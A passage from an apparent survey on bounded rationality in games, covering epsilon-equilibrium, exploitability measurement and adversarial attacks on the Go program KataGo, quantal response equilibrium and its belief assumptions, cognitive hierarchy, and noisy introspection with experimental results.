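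Following a 1986 paper by Radner, Friedman and Oprea also point out that a player who never defects first loses at most 14 + 4 − 10 = 8 points over the whole game compared with the best response, no matter when the opponent plans to defect. Defecting too early is much worse. A player who defects from round 51 onwards against an opponent who would have cooperated to the end loses 294 points.

The result depends on averaging. Defecting gains a player 4 points whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand, and ε shrinks only because we divide that gain by the number of rounds. In round 100, a cooperating player gives up 4 of the 14 points available. This is a large mistake in a logit model that applies noise separately at each decision, and at λ = 1 the model predicts cooperation in the last round only 1.8% of the time.

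People cooperate in finite games. In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, students played for 60 seconds at a time. With the payoffs above, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 75% when the minute consisted of eight rounds, 93% when players could switch at any moment, and zero when they chose only once. A model based on epsilon-equilibrium predicted 59%, 97% and zero. But Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that many other epsilon-equilibria exist. To get definite predictions, they had to assume simple cutoff strategies and discard some of the remaining equilibria, so the fit supports those assumptions at least as much as it supports epsilon-equilibrium.

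### Measuring exploitability

Researchers measure ε for game-playing agents mostly in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. All Nash equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. A strategy's exploitability is how far its expected payoff falls below that value when it faces the opponent that does best against it. Suppose a program plays matching pennies for $1 a game and shows heads 60% of the time. An opponent who always bets on heads wins 60% of the games and loses 40%, so the program's exploitability is 20 cents per game. If the two players' strategies have exploitabilities e₁ and e₂, they form an epsilon-equilibrium with ε no larger than e₁ + e₂.

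In a small game, a computer can calculate this exactly. It holds the strategy fixed and works backwards from the possible endings, picking the opponent's best action at every decision. In poker, the opponent cannot see the other player's cards, so the computer has to pick one action for all the situations that look the same to the opponent, weighting each by how likely the fixed strategy is to have led there.

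Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, did this for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program improved its strategy by playing against itself for 68.5 days on 200 computers. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per game.

"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" also gives a principled reason for stopping at an exploitability of about one thousandth of a big blind per game. If somebody played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always with the best possible counter-strategy, they would play about 61 million games. Luck makes the result of a single game vary by about 5 big blinds, so even after that many games, an edge of one thousandth of a big blind per game could not be reliably distinguished from zero. Few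 applications offer such a natural threshold for a "small" ε.

The method fails in larger games because it must visit the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces the perfect opponent with one that learns to beat the fixed agent using search and reinforcement learning. In small games the resulting estimate converges to the true exploitability. In large games it is only a lower bound, since the best possible opponent does at least as well as the trained one. Beating the agent proves that it is exploitable, but the trained opponent may fail because it trained too little or in the wrong way.

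### Attacking superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far KataGo was from that ideal. They trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let the attacker use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

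Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

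The logit rule describes this failure poorly. With λ fitted to KataGo's ordinary games, such a serious blunder would be very unlikely. But KataGo blundered in nearly every game against this attacker, because the attacker steered it into positions that self-play rarely produced.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun some self-play games from hand-made positions containing such rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original architecture was at fault. They then trained new attackers against each program.

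| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 0.47 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 65% | 0.15 |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | 65,536 | 56% | 0.06 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 0.31 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | no bound |
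| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 0.28 |

The last column counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the players alternate colours, perfect play guarantees winning half the games, so the attacker's win rate minus 0.5 is a lower bound on exploitability, which can be at most 0.5. A win rate of 42% gives no useful bound, but it is still alarming when the attacker plays so badly in general.

The rows do not rank the defences, because the attackers differed in method and training. Results for the program from the nine rounds show how much the choice of attacker matters. One attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. More search had not fixed the problem, though, because another attacker won 42% of games at 65,536.

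Defences worked well against fixed attacks. KataGo's extra training stopped the original attacker completely, but new attackers found variations on the ring, and one found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the two architectures greatly reduced the original attacker's success rate, which had been 70.44%. Results against an existing attacker are weak evidence of exploitability, which depends on how the new program does against its best opponent. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge such rings correctly.

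The gap between ordinary strength and worst-case strength appears to persist. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing like a fool, even after giving the program nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is an expert's opinion rather than a controlled test, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that human experts can copy the ring attack.

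### When to use ε and when to use λ

λ is more useful for predicting how often an agent will choose each action, because ε allows too many patterns of play, but ε is better for judging how badly the agent could do against someone looking for its weaknesses. For example, when the matching pennies program that shows heads 60% of the time plays an opponent who mixes evenly, heads and tails earn the same. The logit rule then predicts 50–50 play at every λ, so the program's choices reveal nothing about its λ, yet its exploitability is still 20 cents. In a game too large for an exact calculation, measured exploitability should be reported with the attacker's training budget, because a low figure from an attacker that had little training is weak evidence of safety.

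Measuring exploitability also requires fewer assumptions about the agent. The evaluator chooses the payoffs and can calculate the loss in them whether or not the agent was pursuing them. Explaining the loss is harder, because the agent may have had different preferences. Levine treats ε as a measure of how far a player's true preferences may differ from the ones in the model. Someone who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game, for example, may value fairness and have made no error.

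Outside zero-sum games, a low ε does not mean a good outcome. Two agents that defect in all 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have an ε of zero and earn 4 points per round, while a pair that cooperates throughout has an ε of 0.04 and earns 10.

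## What players must know about each other's noise

Quantal response equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about how the others play, even though it allows for mistakes and so may seem not to need common knowledge of rationality. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) calls this assumption of correct beliefs mutual consistency. In a game played once, players would have to work out those beliefs from what they know about each other.

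### Rational players with private shocks

Structural QRE, which treats noise as private shocks to payoffs, is the easier version to examine because its players never err. Liu and Maccheroni ask what such players would do if they reasoned only from what they know. Each player belongs to a large population whose members share a payoff table, but each member also has a personal shock to the value of every action, which nobody else sees. Liu and Maccheroni make three assumptions:

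- Everyone maximizes expected payoff, shocks included.
- There is common belief that everyone does so.
- Everyone's beliefs agree with the true distribution of shocks, and this too is common belief.

None of these assumptions requires players to predict each other's choices correctly. The deletion procedure now works on pairs of a shock and an action. It removes a pair if no belief that the assumptions still allow would make the action a best response for a player with that shock. Liu and Maccheroni use the term Δp-rationalizable for the choice frequencies that survive every round, where p is the distribution of shocks.

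Their first example is matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The shocks are independent and uniform between −2 and 2. Suppose the player who wants to match expects the opponent to play Heads with probability q. Before shocks, the expected payoff from Heads exceeds that from Tails by 2q − 1, so this player picks Heads if the shock to Heads exceeds the shock to Tails by at least 1 − 2q.

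1. At first, q could be anything from 0 to 1. Even at q = 0, a player whose shocks differ by 1 or more in favour of Heads will pick Heads. The chance of this is 9/32, or 28%. Another 28% will pick Tails whatever they believe.
2. Everyone can work this out, so nobody can believe that Heads has a probability below 9/32. At q = 9/32, the required difference between the shocks falls to 7/16, and at least 40% of players must pick Heads.
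3. In general, a lower bound of q in one round becomes (3 + 2q)²/32 in the next. The bounds go 0, 0.28, 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.488 and on towards 1/2.

The same calculation applies to Tails and to the other player. Since the lower bound on each action's probability ends up at 1/2, both players must play 50–50, which is the QRE. Players can therefore reach the QRE in this game by reasoning alone.

### Where the reasoning stops short

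That result depends on large shocks. If the shocks lie between −3/4 and 3/4, the lower bounds rise only to 1/8. If they lie between −1/2 and 1/2, the bounds stay at 0, because almost nobody has shocks large enough to settle the choice regardless of belief. The QRE is 50–50 in all three cases. Oddly, the assumptions restrict play less as the players get closer to exact maximization.

Liu and Maccheroni's second example is the asymmetric matching pennies game with k = 10, with 1 subtracted from every payoff and logit shocks at λ = 5. In its only QRE, Row plays Top about 70% of the time and Column plays Left about 12% of the time. But the lower bounds on all four actions are below 1%. Row could play Top anywhere from about 1% to nearly 100% of the time without violating any of the three assumptions.

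Two theorems put these examples in order. The first states that every structural QRE is Δp-rationalizable, just as every action played in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable. The second covers games with two players and two actions each, and gives two conditions under which the lower bound on an action rises all the way to that action's lowest probability in any QRE. Either condition is enough:

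- One player's payoff gap between their two actions is the same whatever the other player does.
- Encouragement is mutual. If Column's Left makes Top more attractive to Row, then Row's Top makes Left more attractive to Column.

Matching pennies fails the second condition because Left makes Top more attractive, but Top makes Left less attractive. The example with large uniform shocks shows that the bounds can still converge, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary when there is only one QRE. The conditions are also necessary when there are several QREs.

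A vaccination game in the same paper does meet the second condition. Health workers are more vulnerable than the public, and each group would rather the other got vaccinated, so if one group refuses, vaccination becomes more attractive to the other. With λ = 0.5, the bounds converge to the only QRE, in which about 60% of health workers and 3% of the public get vaccinated.

Even when a game meets the condition, the assumptions may allow a wide range of play. The stag hunt with a safe payoff of 1 has three QREs at λ = 5, with joining probabilities from 0.8% to over 99.9%. The bounds converge to those two extremes, so any joining probability between them remains possible, including one half, which is not a QRE. In larger games the reasoning usually rules out even less. Liu and Maccheroni prove that no two-player game satisfies the mutual condition once either player has three or more actions,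 except in cases with constant payoff gaps. For most games, QRE must therefore assume correct beliefs in addition to rationality and a known distribution of shocks.

### What each version of QRE takes for granted

Structural QRE is consistent with full common belief in rationality. It replaces common knowledge of exact payoffs with common knowledge of the distribution of payoff shocks. With logit shocks, players know the shape of the distribution and the value of λ, and know that the others know them. Ann must therefore know the exact distribution of Bob's payoffs, though not their values on a given day.

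Regular QRE needs a different justification. Its payoffs are fixed and its noise is error, so players would be wrong to believe that everyone always maximizes. Gair, Iyer and Velu (2021) object in *Probabilistic choice models* that people who make mistakes presumably don't know they are making them, so it is strange to assume that each player knows how the other errs. This seems too strong. A typist can know that she gets about one word in a hundred wrong without knowing which ones. The objection is stronger against the assumption that two strangers in a one-shot game know each other's λ.

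An infinite chain of beliefs is unnecessary. For two players who use Luce's ratio rule, Gair and colleagues argue that it is enough for each to follow the rule, believe that the other does, and be right about what the other expects. The logit rule could replace Luce's. Gair and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions don't explain how the players came to be right, but repeated play with feedback could. A player who has seen how often past opponents chose each action can respond to those frequencies without knowing λ or having a view about rationality. This makes regular QRE easier to defend for experienced players than for players in a first encounter.

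### Weaker assumptions about the other player

Other models require players to know less about each other's noise. Ann and Bob's game is a convenient test of how much Ann must know about Bob to rule out z. Whatever Bob believes about Ann, his payoff from r is at least 2 lower than from his best action. Ann's z is a best response only if Bob plays r with a probability of at least 36%, or about 0.5% in the version where her payoff from (z, r) is 400.

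One approach replaces certainty with a minimum probability. A player p-believes a statement if they give it a probability of at least p. A statement is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on. Monderer and Samet introduced this idea in 1989 to study games in which players are unsure of the payoffs (recounted in Germano and Zuazo-Garin, 2015, *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria*). Hu (2007) applied it to rationality in *On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality*. Rational players with common p-belief in rationality choose only p-rationalizable actions. These are the actions that survive repeated deletion when each belief may put a probability of up to 1 − p on actions already deleted. Ann's z is deleted if p is above 64% in the original game, but only if p is above 99.5% in the version with the 400.

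Hu proved that the p-rationalizable set approaches the ordinary rationalizable set as p approaches 1. The example shows that the payoffs determine how close to 1 p must be. A minimum probability limits only how often a player expects others to fail to maximize, so the player may think the mistakes that lose others the most payoff are as likely as those that lose them the least.

Germano and Zuazo-Garin make p measurable by using observed choice frequencies to calculate a minimum share of each player's actions that is consistent with common knowledge of payoff maximization. The share is about 96% for penalty kicks in European professional football. It is about 70% in a game devised by the economist David Kreps, even though 68% of the column players chose an option outside the one outcome consistent with common knowledge of rationality. That option pays 30 whatever Row does, while the equilibrium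 option pays either 50 or −250, so the safe option is better unless Column is more than 93% sure that Row will make the choice that gives Column 50. Most of these players probably chose the safe option because they had modest doubts about what Row would do.

The precise definition matters a great deal here, as Morris (1999) warns in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. In Germano and Zuazo-Garin's setting, players know whether they themselves are maximizing, so requiring common p-belief in rationality in every possible situation implies full rationality for any p above zero. Their own condition therefore requires only that each player always assign a probability of at least p to the other players being rational.

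Players' doubt about each other's rationality can also grow with each further layer of belief. *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, by Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), uses a game in which two players gain from attacking together if conditions are good. Only one player observes the conditions. If they are good, the players' computers exchange automatic confirmations, each with a 50% chance of getting lost. Under common belief in rationality, neither player attacks however many confirmations arrive, because a player who has received none won't attack, and the same reasoning then applies to a player who has received one, two and so on. This still holds if confidence in rationality stays above two thirds at every layer. If that confidence falls towards zero at higher layers, attacking becomes a reasonable choice again after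 enough messages.

*Common belief in approximate rationality* (Mounir, Perea and Tsakas, 2018) makes the size of mistakes matter again. A player is ε-rational if their choice gives up no more than ε, given their own beliefs. For every ε, each player believes with probability at least F(ε) that the opponent is ε-rational. Suppose that F(0) = 0.7 and F(1) = 0.99, so that Ann is at least 70% sure that Bob maximizes exactly and at least 99% sure that he gives up no more than 1. Bob gives up at least 2 if he plays r, so she gives r a probability of at most 1%. That rules out z in the original game but not in the version with the 400. Ann needs no formula for Bob's errors, but the model assumes that the functions F are common knowledge. Two players could more plausibly agree on such minimum probabilities than on an exact distribution of shocks.

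Utility-proportional beliefs put the noise into beliefs and leave choices exact. In *Utility proportional beliefs*, Bach and Perea (2014) assume that the probabilities Ann gives to any two of Bob's actions differ in proportion to their expected payoffs for him:

b(a) − b(a′) = s × (U(a) − U(a′)) / (Bob's payoff range),

where s is a sensitivity parameter. Everyone believes that everyone forms beliefs in this way. Bach and Perea favour the largest s that never produces a negative probability. At that value, r has a probability of exactly 0 and z is out in both versions of the game. At half that value, r has a probability of 1/6, and z is Ann's only best response in the version with the 400.

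In two-player games, this model gives a single set of beliefs. With the largest s, in matching pennies with k = 8, Column expects Top 64% of the time and Row expects Left 36% of the time. Each then maximizes expected payoff given these beliefs, so Row always plays Top and Column always plays Right. These predictions are fairly close to the results of Holt and Goeree's one-shot experiment, where people chose Top 96% of the time and Left 16%. But when Gair and colleagues tested the model on ten of the twelve two-action games that Selten and Chmura had run with people, it fitted worse than Nash equilibrium. One reason is that it predicts a single action with certainty, while people mix. Setting s to its maximum instead of estimating it from the data may also have worsened the fit.

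### Copies, other models and people

Two copies of a language model come closest to sharing a known noise distribution, because they have the same choice probabilities when given the same prompt and temperature. If a copy could answer the question from the other player's position many times, it could estimate how the other will play. It would then have the correct beliefs that regular QRE requires without needing to know λ, but only if it knew that its opponent was a copy running at the same settings.

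Structural QRE fits copies of the same model less well. Liu and Maccheroni assume that a player's own shock reveals nothing about anyone else's. This holds when the shocks come from independent token draws, but not when they come from the prompt. If the prompt's wording makes one copy lean towards Heads, it probably makes the other lean the same way, so in matching pennies a copy that leans towards Heads but wants to mismatch should play Tails.

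A model can't learn about a different model by sampling itself. It would need outside evidence, such as test results showing how often the other model gives up more than a certain amount of payoff. Such results could support a minimum probability like the ones Hu or Mounir and colleagues use, but only for situations similar to the tests. For example, KataGo's ordinary games would have been a poor basis for predicting its blunders against a trained attacker.

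When a model plays a person, the model is likely to know more about how its opponent plays. It may have read many reports of how people play standard games, while the person may have little idea how the model will choose and even less idea what it expects of them. The person also can't be sure that the payoff table gives the model's objective, which p-belief in rationality assumes. In a first encounter, a rough minimum probability that the other player is rational may be the most that both sides can reasonably assume.

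## Choosing a model when error rates are not common knowledge

Two strangers may be able to assume only a minimum probability that the other is rational, but that assumption doesn't predict how often either will choose each action. Quantal response equilibrium predicts these frequencies, provided that everyone knows everyone else's precision λ. Several models keep the logit response without requiring this knowledge. They differ in what each player believes about the others, and fitting different models to the same choices can give very different estimates of λ.

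### Wrong beliefs about λ

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, let precision vary from player to player. In a game between players i and j, player i follows the logit rule with a personal precision λᵢ, which gives each action a some probability Pᵢ(a | λᵢ). Player i's expected payoffs depend on what i thinks j will do. Player i doesn't know λⱼ but has a probability density fᵢ(λ) for it, and so expects j to choose action c with probability

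∫ Pⱼ(c | λ) fᵢ(λ) dλ.

In a subjective QRE, these equations hold for both players at every λ. The density fᵢ can be wrong, and it can depend on i's own precision. The model still makes the strong assumption that the functions P are common knowledge, so player i knows exactly what an opponent with λ = 0.5 or λ = 2 would do and can be mistaken only about which λ the opponent has.

Almost any behaviour might follow from some set of beliefs, so Rogers and colleagues study two restricted versions. Heterogeneous QRE requires fᵢ to be the true distribution of λ, known to all. If everyone has the same λ, it reduces to ordinary QRE. In truncated QRE, a player with precision λᵢ cannot imagine anyone whose precision exceeds a bound θ(λᵢ), which is higher for more precise players. Up to the bound, the player has the proportions right:

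fᵢ(λ) = f(λ) / F(θ(λᵢ)) for λ ≤ θ(λᵢ), and 0 above it,

where f is the true density and F(θ) is the share of players at or below θ. One argument for the bound is that people tend to overrate their own skill. Another is that a player who could work out what a more precise player would do would probably start doing it.

Suppose that in matching pennies with k = 8, half the players in each role have λ = 0 and half have λ = 2. In the heterogeneous QRE, Row plays Top 74% of the time on average. Column players with λ = 2 know this and choose Left only 27% of the time. If players with λ = 2 can instead imagine only opponents with λ = 0, Column players with λ = 2 expect Row to choose at random. Left and Right then seem equally good to them, so they choose Left half the time.

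An analyst who assumed a single λ would get misleading estimates here. Fitting one logit response to each role's average choices in the heterogeneous QRE gives λ = 0.50 for Row and 0.94 for Column, even though both roles contain the same mixture of players and no player has either value of λ.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Older models relax the assumption of correct beliefs by limiting players' steps of reasoning, without adding noise. In level-k models, a level-0 player usually chooses uniformly at random, level 1 best responds to level 0, level 2 best responds to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels in their true proportions, and the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ.

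At τ = 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. In matching pennies, every Row player above level 0 chooses Top. Column players at level 1 are indifferent and split evenly, while those at level 2 or higher choose Right. The model therefore predicts Top 89% of the time and Left 28% of the time.

Rogers and colleagues show that cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case of truncated QRE, even though it seems to be the opposite of QRE because its players choose exactly but have wrong beliefs. In their construction, a player who takes k steps has precision λ = kγ and believes that all other players take fewer steps. As γ grows, level-1 players approach a best response to random play. Level-2 players then have nearly the same beliefs as in cognitive hierarchy, so they approach its best response too, and the same argument applies to each higher level. Players above some high level are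 too rare to matter. The choice probabilities therefore converge to those of cognitive hierarchy in almost all games, except those where players at some level are exactly indifferent between actions.

This version of truncated QRE is also easier to compute than an ordinary QRE. Each level depends only on lower ones, so a program can start at level 0 and work up without solving for a fixed point.

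### Seventeen matrix games and a bet

Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 17 matrix games once each, with a new random opponent every time. The table converts their log-likelihood for each model (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed choices) into a score, on which uniform random choice gets 0% and a model that exactly reproduced the observed frequencies would get 100%.

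| Model | Fitted parameters | Refitted for each game | One fit for all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | λ | 71% | 50% |
| Heterogeneous QRE | mean and spread of λ | 72% | 53% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | τ | 82% | 33% |
| Truncated QRE | γ and τ | 86% | 60% |

Allowing λ to vary while keeping beliefs correct barely changed the fit, and the estimated spread in λ was not statistically significant in any single game. Letting players underestimate each other improved the fit more. Truncated QRE fitted better than QRE in 15 of the 17 games, though it has one more parameter.

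Cognitive hierarchy did well only when τ could change from game to game. With one τ for all games, the estimate was 0.53, which puts 59% of the students at level 0, choosing at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, found a similar range, 0.51 to 0.59, from ten data sets that include this one. Truncated QRE, which lets people make errors at every level, gives τ = 1.57 and only 21% at level 0. Many of the players counted as random in the first estimate may therefore have thought about the game and made mistakes.

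QRE and cognitive hierarchy each predict poorly in some games. In one game with actions A, B and C, 63% of students chose C, and QRE predicted 64%. The best prediction cognitive hierarchy could make was a third for each action. The best response to uniform play is B, the best response to B is A, and the best response to A is B again, so this chain of reasoning never reaches C, even though both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium. Cognitive hierarchy was more accurate in a matching pennies game that listed Bottom twice for Row and Right twice for Column. Row players chose Top 78% of the time, and cognitive hierarchy predicted 73%. QRE predicted only 51%, because a logit player gives each copy of an action its own share of the probability.

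The students also played 25 rounds of a betting game that tests chains of reasoning directly. One of four states, A, B, C or D, is drawn with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the state is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Player 2 learns whether it is A, D, or one of the middle two. If both bet, they receive the amounts below. If either declines, each plays another game worth 36 on average.

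| State | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

A rational Player 2 never bets in A. If Player 1 learns "A or B", a bet can therefore take place only in B, where it pays 7, so Player 1 should decline. Player 2 can then get at most 15 by betting after learning "B or C", and should also decline. Player 1 can then get only 19 by betting after learning "C or D". Common belief in rationality thus rules out every bet.

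In A and D, player 2 can choose correctly without considering what the other player will do. Player 2 bet 5.5% of the time in A and 96.7% in D. On "B or C", where declining takes three steps of reasoning, player 2 bet about 45% of the time. QRE predicted too many errors in the easy cases, with betting rates of 13% in A and 79% in D. Cognitive hierarchy was nearly right in the easy cases but did worse in the harder ones. Truncated QRE fitted best overall.

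### Noisy introspection

In truncated QRE, depth of reasoning differs between people. Goeree and Holt (2000), in *A Model of Noisy Introspection*, place the limit inside each player's own thinking. A player asks what the other will do, what the other expects the player to do, and so on, and each further step is at least as noisy as the last. Write φ_μ(q) for the logit response to belief q with noise parameter μ = 1/λ. The prediction is the limit, as n grows, of

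φ_μ₀(φ_μ₁(… φ_μₙ(q) …)), with μ₀ ≤ μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ … rising without limit.

Here μ₀ is the noise in the player's own choice, μ₁ is the noise in the player's guess about the opponent's choice, and μ₂ is the noise in the player's guess about the opponent's guess. Responses far enough down the chain are nearly uniform whatever their input, so the starting belief q does not affect the result and each game has exactly one prediction. Goeree and Holt prove that the chain converges. Wright and Leyton-Brown use a version with two parameters, λ₀ and t, in which precision at step k is λ₀/tᵏ and t is above 1.

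The simplest version to work through by hand keeps λ at 1 for a fixed number of steps and assumes uniform play beyond those steps. The following example applies it to matching pennies with k = 8.

1. If Column is equally likely to choose Left or Right, Top's advantage is 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3, and Row plays Top with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95. If Row is equally likely to choose Top or Bottom, Column is indifferent and plays Left with probability 0.50.
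2. Row now responds to a Left probability of 0.50, which again gives 0.95. Column responds to a Top probability of 0.95. Left's advantage is 1 − 2 × 0.95 = −0.9, so Column plays Left with probability 0.29.

| Steps | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| QRE | 0.84 | 0.33 |

With more steps, the predictions approach the QRE. At λ = 5 they would swing back and forth forever, and this failure of repeated substitution is why path-following is necessary. Increasing the noise at each step avoids the problem. With λ₀ = 1 and t = 2, the model predicts that Row plays Top 93% of the time and Column plays Left 35% of the time, while Row expects Left 46% of the time. Players can therefore be surprised by what their opponents do, which QRE does not allow.

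In Holt and Goeree's one-shot experiment, the choice rates were 96% for Top and 16% for Left. No logit QRE with a single λ could match these rates, but two steps of noisy introspection at λ = 1.5 come close, giving 99% and 19%. This λ was chosen with the results already known, so the close fit indicates only that the model can produce such play.

Several familiar models are special cases. Constant noise for k steps followed by uniform play gives a noisy level-k model, which becomes ordinary level-k when the noise is zero. If the steps converge, constant noise at every step gives a QRE, or a Nash equilibrium when the noise is zero.

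Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, also compare the model with rationalizability, which repeatedly deletes actions that are never best responses. Replacing best responses with logit responses leaves a single "noisy rationalizable" strategy instead of a set of actions. In the stag hunt with a safe payoff of 1 and λ = 5, common belief in rationality allowed almost any joining probability. Noisy introspection starts from a joining probability of 50%, at which joining is the better choice, and ends above 99%.

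That definite answer depends heavily on the uniform starting point. If the rules of the stag hunt listed the safe option four times under different labels, the reasoning would start from a 20% chance of joining and end with almost everyone staying out. The theory does not specify which list of actions a player has in mind.

Goeree and Holt estimated the parameters of the noisy introspection model from 37 one-shot matrix games and compared its accuracy with Nash equilibrium and logit QRE. On the ten data sets that Wright and Leyton-Brown later assembled, noisy introspection and QRE tended to predict well or badly on the same data sets. This makes some sense, as both assume that everyone draws from the same choice probabilities and that errors are rarer when they lose more payoff. Distinguishing the two models requires games designed for that purpose.

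### The 11–20 game

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised the 11–20 game to study level-k reasoning. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 1 less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice for a player who doesn't think about the opponent, so 19 looks like level 1, 18 like level 2 and 17 like level 3.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang placed the amounts in a row of ten boxes and gave the bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. With the amounts in increasing order, this is the original game. In the "extreme" version, the boxes run from 19 down to 11 and end with 20. If level 0 still picks 20, level 1 should still pick the box to its left, level 2 the next box to the left, and so on, whatever amounts the boxes contain. Half of the 144 subjects in Zurich played these two games and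 a "moderate" version with 19 in the middle. The other half played three corresponding games with amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8.

In the original order, 20 made up 10% of choices, and 17, 18 and 19 together made up 77%, much as Arad and Rubinstein had found. Moving the boxes raised the share picking 20 to 18% in the moderate version and 27% in the extreme one. Many subjects in the extreme version also chose 19, and a level-k analyst would have to classify them as level 9.

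Their choice makes sense if opponents are noisy. Taking 19 instead of 20 gives up 1 point, so it is worthwhile if the opponent picks the neighbouring box more than 5% of the time. In the extreme version, the supposed level-1 choice is 11, which gives up 9 points and is worthwhile only if more than 45% of opponents pick 20. Only 27% did, so choosing 11 earned 16.4 on average, less than the 20 available for certain.

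The subjects' stated beliefs support this explanation. They guessed how many of the 23 other people in the room would choose each box. Most guesses covered three to seven boxes, and in the 11–20 games nobody put all 23 people in a single box, which is what an ordinary level-k player would do.

Goeree and colleagues fitted each model to the original 11–20 game alone, then used it to predict choices in the other five games and beliefs in all six. The scores again run from 0% for uniform guessing to 100% for the observed frequencies. All the models in this table assign lower probabilities to errors that lose more payoff.

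| Model | λ per point | Score on choices | Score on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, level 0 picks 20 | 0.14 | 60% | −5% |
| Level-k, level 0 picks at random | 0.77 | 49% | −1% |
| Nash with logit errors | 0.44 | 63% | 44% |
| QRE | 0.32 | 79% | 66% |
| Noisy introspection | 0.54 | 81% | 64% |

The two models whose players expect others to err did best on both counts. (Nash equilibrium's score on beliefs overstates its accuracy, because it includes an error rate fitted to those same beliefs.) Adding noise to level-k choices was not enough, since its players still expected opponents to make no mistakes. Level-k also predicts poorly when level 0 picks at random (second row), even though level 1 then does choose 19 in the extreme version.

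The λ column matters just as much for interpreting a noise parameter. Every value in it was fitted to the same 216 choices by 72 people, with the same payoffs, yet the highest is more than five times the lowest. A fitted λ accounts for whatever the assumed beliefs fail to explain, so a reported λ should come with the model of beliefs used to fit it.

QRE and noisy introspection predicted about equally well overall, but noisy introspection better predicted how often individuals repeated their choices. Subjects played each game three times without feedback, and in 27% of cases they made the same choice all three times. QRE predicted 6%, and noisy introspection, which allowed for different levels, predicted 17%. Some of the variation treated as noise in QRE therefore came from stable differences between people, which noisy introspection captured only in part.

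Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, also found that results differed between combined and individual data. In a set of simple games where players want to avoid matching, none of the popular models predicted the most common pattern in the combined choices, but noisy introspection accounted for about half of the individual observations.

### When the beliefs are noisy

All of these models put randomness into the response to a belief. Noisy belief equilibrium, which Evan Friedman proposed in 2019, puts it into the belief instead. Players always choose a best response to their beliefs, but those beliefs vary randomly around the truth from one occasion to the next.

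Suppose that Column plays Left 25% of the time and that Row's belief about this is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50%. At k = 8, Row's best response is Top whenever the belief exceeds 12.5%, so Row plays Top 75% of the time. At k = 10, the threshold falls to 10% and Top rises to 80%. This is an own-payoff effect without any errors in choosing. An analyst who assumed correct beliefs would fit λ = 1.1 to the 75% figure, even though Row always best-responds to its belief.

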